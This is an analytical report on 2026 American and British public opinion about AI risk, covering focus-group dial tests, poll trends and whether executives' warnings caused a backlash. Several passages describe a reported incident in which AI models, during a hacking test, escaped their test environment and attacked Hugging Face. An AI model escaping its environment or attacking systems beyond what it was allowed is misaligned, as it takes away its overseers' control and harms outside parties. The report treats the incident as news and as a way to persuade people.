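Developers would find it easier to write consensus messages about AI's benefits than about its risks, because experts agree much more about the benefits. In Stanford HAI's figures, a large majority of AI experts expected AI to improve medical care. A company could truthfully publish that, and the 2026 experiments suggest the message might work. A company that used consensus messages wherever experts agreed would therefore tell people mostly good news. If the public heard a lot about expert agreement on medicine and nothing about expert disagreement on extinction, it would get a slanted picture even though every statement was true.

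Warnings also have difficulty persuading people through hope. A message that scientists agree on a danger gives people no hope unless it also includes what scientists could do about it. In 2026 the companies mostly asked for more time, and their methods for controlling advanced systems were still imperfect.

### Three executives and a real incident

Engagious, a message-testing firm, tested warnings from company heads on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It ran two rounds, on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen so that researchers can see which parts of a script appeal to them or put them off.

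The firm was looking for the most convincing case for safety rules. Its scripts started with problems people already recognised, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and regulation. In July the firm used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

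For August, the firm replaced the three executives with a story about an actual incident. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had escaped the test environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack had come from. The immediate damage was limited, and many people called the incident a "warning shot".

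The story persuaded participants far more than the executives had. Many were horrified, and some brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about present problems and future risks, though they still preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation".

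These were a handful of group sessions, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the incident. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more successful argument that AI is dehumanising. Three weeks of AI news had also passed. Participants heard one another's reactions, so one horrified person may have influenced the rest. The sessions are a good source of hypotheses, which a survey experiment comparing the two scripts could test cheaply.

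The conservatives' reaction to the executives is surprising, since Musk is popular on the right and conservatives and liberals rate AI scientists almost equally. Perhaps conservatives in these groups saw the names as an argument from authority and disliked it, or perhaps they distrusted the other two men enough to cancel out Musk's appeal. Because one script named all three men, we can't tell these explanations apart.

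A script praising AI did badly with both sides, and participants didn't believe its claims about health, food production and the economy. However, the firm was looking for the best case for regulation, so it may not have written the strongest case against it.

The firm's July finding is relevant to the gateway belief model because people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch". If this pattern holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince anyone of existential risk to win support for safety rules, though they would still need to if they wanted people to understand why some of those rules exist.

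### Why an incident might persuade people

People who hear a warning about the future have to decide whether to trust the speaker. The Hugging Face incident had already happened, and the victim had reported it to the police. A suspicious listener could suspect a company of exaggerating a forecast to attract investors, but would find it harder to believe that a company had invented an attack by its own product on another firm.

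The incident also contradicts several objections to the 2023 statement, including the claims that AI does only what its makers intend and that it couldn't yet do harm. It doesn't address the most common objection, that other problems matter more, and it provides little evidence about extinction. A break-in with limited damage shows that a model can escape its makers' control, but not how often that will happen or whether people could recover from a worse case. People who thought such an escape was impossible are right to conclude that it's possible, but concluding that it's inevitable would be an overreaction.

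Most of the August participants had not heard of the incident, about a month after OpenAI disclosed it and despite coverage in *Time* and elsewhere. So the persuasion came from a moderator reading a clear account to people who had agreed to listen. In ordinary life, a developer that discloses an incident depends on the press to report it and on people to read the coverage.

People may also learn about a company from an incident when they should be learning about the technology. In its *Focus Poll* (May 2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked people how they felt about an earlier incident involving AI. The most common response was outrage and disgust, at 34%, and many people blamed Elon Musk personally. At least 13% hadn't heard of the incident. People who blame the owner may conclude that a better owner would solve the problem, and stop thinking about whether anyone can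 control such systems.

Companies can also gain from real events. Slingshot Strategies also asked about Anthropic's refusal to let the American military use Claude to spy on the population or to run weapons without human control, after which the government blacklisted the company and turned to OpenAI. Supporters of both parties praised the refusal, and some people took the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. The question described the refusal sympathetically, which probably inflated the praise. Still, a company seeking publicity would be less likely to lose a government customer over a principle, and people seem to have recognized this.

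### Are the warnings to blame for the backlash?

In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of the public conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that a man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home a week earlier. Authorities found a manifesto in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity. Lehane wanted companies to explain why AI would be good for people and their families. Others in and around the industry have made similar complaints, including the critics who compared Anthropic's film with an airline advertising its safety.

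The attack shows that fear of extinction can be part of one violent man's reasoning, but it can't explain why millions of people dislike AI. Angelo cites an NBC News poll in which 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, and names causes besides talk of doom, such as predictions of job losses, rising electricity bills and danger to children.

Lehane's account is also awkward for his own company. Altman signed the 2023 statement and was asking for slower development by September 2026.

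In an August statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei gave the opposing explanation, blaming a decades-old crisis of trust more than any warnings from AI leaders. He thought the fairest criticism was that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", and said that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust.

If warnings drive the backlash, public opinion of AI should worsen after the most prominent ones. If distrust and a lack of benefits drive it, opinion should already have been poor before the warnings, and a burst of them should make little difference.

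Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern has grown over the years, mostly in a single jump. The share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and it was 52% again in June 2026. The 2023 statement appeared during those eight months, but GPT-4 also came out and millions of people used a chatbot for the first time. The timing therefore doesn't settle the matter, since Lehane could attribute the rise to the statement and Amodei could attribute it to the chatbots.

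Later changes in opinion are harder for Lehane to explain. Surveys by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes improved for two years after 2023, as Semafor reported, although the executives didn't withdraw their warnings. Opinion then worsened. By May 2026, 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but still higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*.

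### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

The most prominent warnings so far came in the summer and early autumn of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slowdown.

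A single poll can't show that the warnings changed public opinion, though several headlines from those weeks suggest they did. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe the industry's leaders when they say AI could destroy humanity, but the "now" in the title implies a change that one poll can't show. The same limit applies to the AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, which Scripps News reported in October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Testing the two explanations requires asking the same question at two dates.

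The table collects questions that pollsters asked in the same way more than once. One question, from UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), is about politics.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 |
| The same question (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 |
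| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | +8 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 | +11 |
| President Trump has handled AI poorly (UMass Poll) | 50%, March 2026 | 57%, September 2026 | +7 |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | +19 |
| The same question, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | −1 |

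The two Quinnipiac University polls from 2026 are the best test because one came before the letter, the Hugging Face incident and many of the September warnings, and the other came after. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% in both polls, and the share expecting harm fell by 2 points. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points. If September's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points (√(3.3² + 3.3²)), so a true rise of more than about 3 points in the share expecting harm is unlikely.

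The big shift had come earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting harm rose by 11 points, the share expecting good fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Many people seem to have formed an opinion of AI during that year, mostly a negative one.

This timing counts against the idea that warnings of catastrophe caused the backlash, but the question asks only about harm in people's day-to-day lives. The summer's news could have convinced someone that AI might escape human control without changing their answer, because AI still helped them write emails. Concern about catastrophe may therefore have risen without affecting the results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a different trend, based on polling on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared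 with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

British polling also hints that the warnings had an effect. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out in September after a week of warnings. Britain had no midterm campaign, so American politics is a less likely cause of the worry there, but Britons had also read about the incident and had their own reasons to distrust the companies.

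### Warnings about jobs

The polls are consistent with a narrower version of Lehane's argument. In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and the head of Microsoft's AI division later predicted that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of workers who worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%.

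The job market had not changed enough to explain this. Angelo notes that employers added 178,000 jobs in March 2026 and unemployment was 4.3%, so most people can't have been generalising from layoffs around them. They were responding to things they had read or heard, including the executives' predictions and announcements by companies such as Block and Snap that they were replacing staff with AI. People were also using AI more themselves. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% over the same period, and people who see a chatbot do an hour's work in a minute may draw their own conclusions about employment without hearing an executive's prediction.

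This fits the message tests, in which warnings about jobs did better than warnings about extinction. It also means the executives' most effective warnings may have been about job losses, which are not an advanced AI risk in the strict sense.

### Old distrust and recent change

Amodei's explanation has the opposite weakness. Decades-old distrust can explain why opinion is poor, but it hardly changes, so it can't explain a rise of 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 76% of Americans said businesses weren't open enough about how they use AI, and about the same share said they could trust AI's answers only some of the time or hardly ever. Both figures were much the same in April 2025.

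People also distrust AI more than they distrust business in general. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories, after adjusting for how well people know each one. If this distrust only reflected a general suspicion of business, AI should rank closer to the middle. Trust in the AI industry had also been rising until it peaked in October 2025.

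Missing benefits explain the recent change better, but not completely. Use of AI kept growing while trust declined, so people evidently found it useful. Rutgers found that worry isn't limited to people who avoid AI. Americans may accept that a chatbot helps them and still think most of the gains will go to someone else. That view is closer to what Amodei describes than a complaint about the product.

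Neither explanation rules out the other. Distrust affects how people interpret a warning, and a prediction of mass unemployment might lead to planning if it comes from a trusted institution but anger if it comes from an AI company. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who had heard the warnings with people who hadn't. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude. Amodei's warnings may have reached many people as a headline about "an AI boss" whose company they didn't know.

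### What else happened between March and September

The Quinnipiac University polls can't show whether warnings changed opinion, because several things could have affected it at once. Altman's home was attacked in April, Anthropic's film ran in July, towns across the country were arguing over data centers, and a midterm campaign was under way. The 7-point rise in disapproval of the president's handling of AI suggests that many people were starting to see AI through party politics. Warnings might have raised the share of people expecting harm by 3 points while growing use of AI lowered it by 5, so the lack of a clear change doesn't show that warnings had no effect.

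Changes in opinion were also mixed after the September warnings. Navigator Research found that Americans were slightly more favourable to AI in October than in September, and Anthropic's pollster found that they expected more from it.

A pollster that interviews people every day, as Morning Consult already does, could get much closer to an answer. When an executive says something alarming without notice, the people interviewed in the five days before and the five days after should differ only in what they could have heard. With 2,000 interviews in each period, the comparison would reliably detect a shift of about 4.4 points on a question that splits people evenly. Researchers would have to choose the dates carefully. The July letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so comparing 23–27 July with 29 July–2 August would separate the letter's effect from that of the first news of the incident,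 but later details about the incident could still affect the result.

Existing surveys provide baselines for measuring slower changes in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 people each, in February–March and June–July, that asked the same core questions about AI. Both finished before the letter. Jain's survey, also from before the summer, asked voters whether extinction from AI was likely and which two issues mattered most to them. If the same questions in 2027 found more voters expecting extinction but no more of them choosing AI as a top issue, that would suggest the summer's warnings and incidents had made people more afraid of AI without making it matter more to how they vote.
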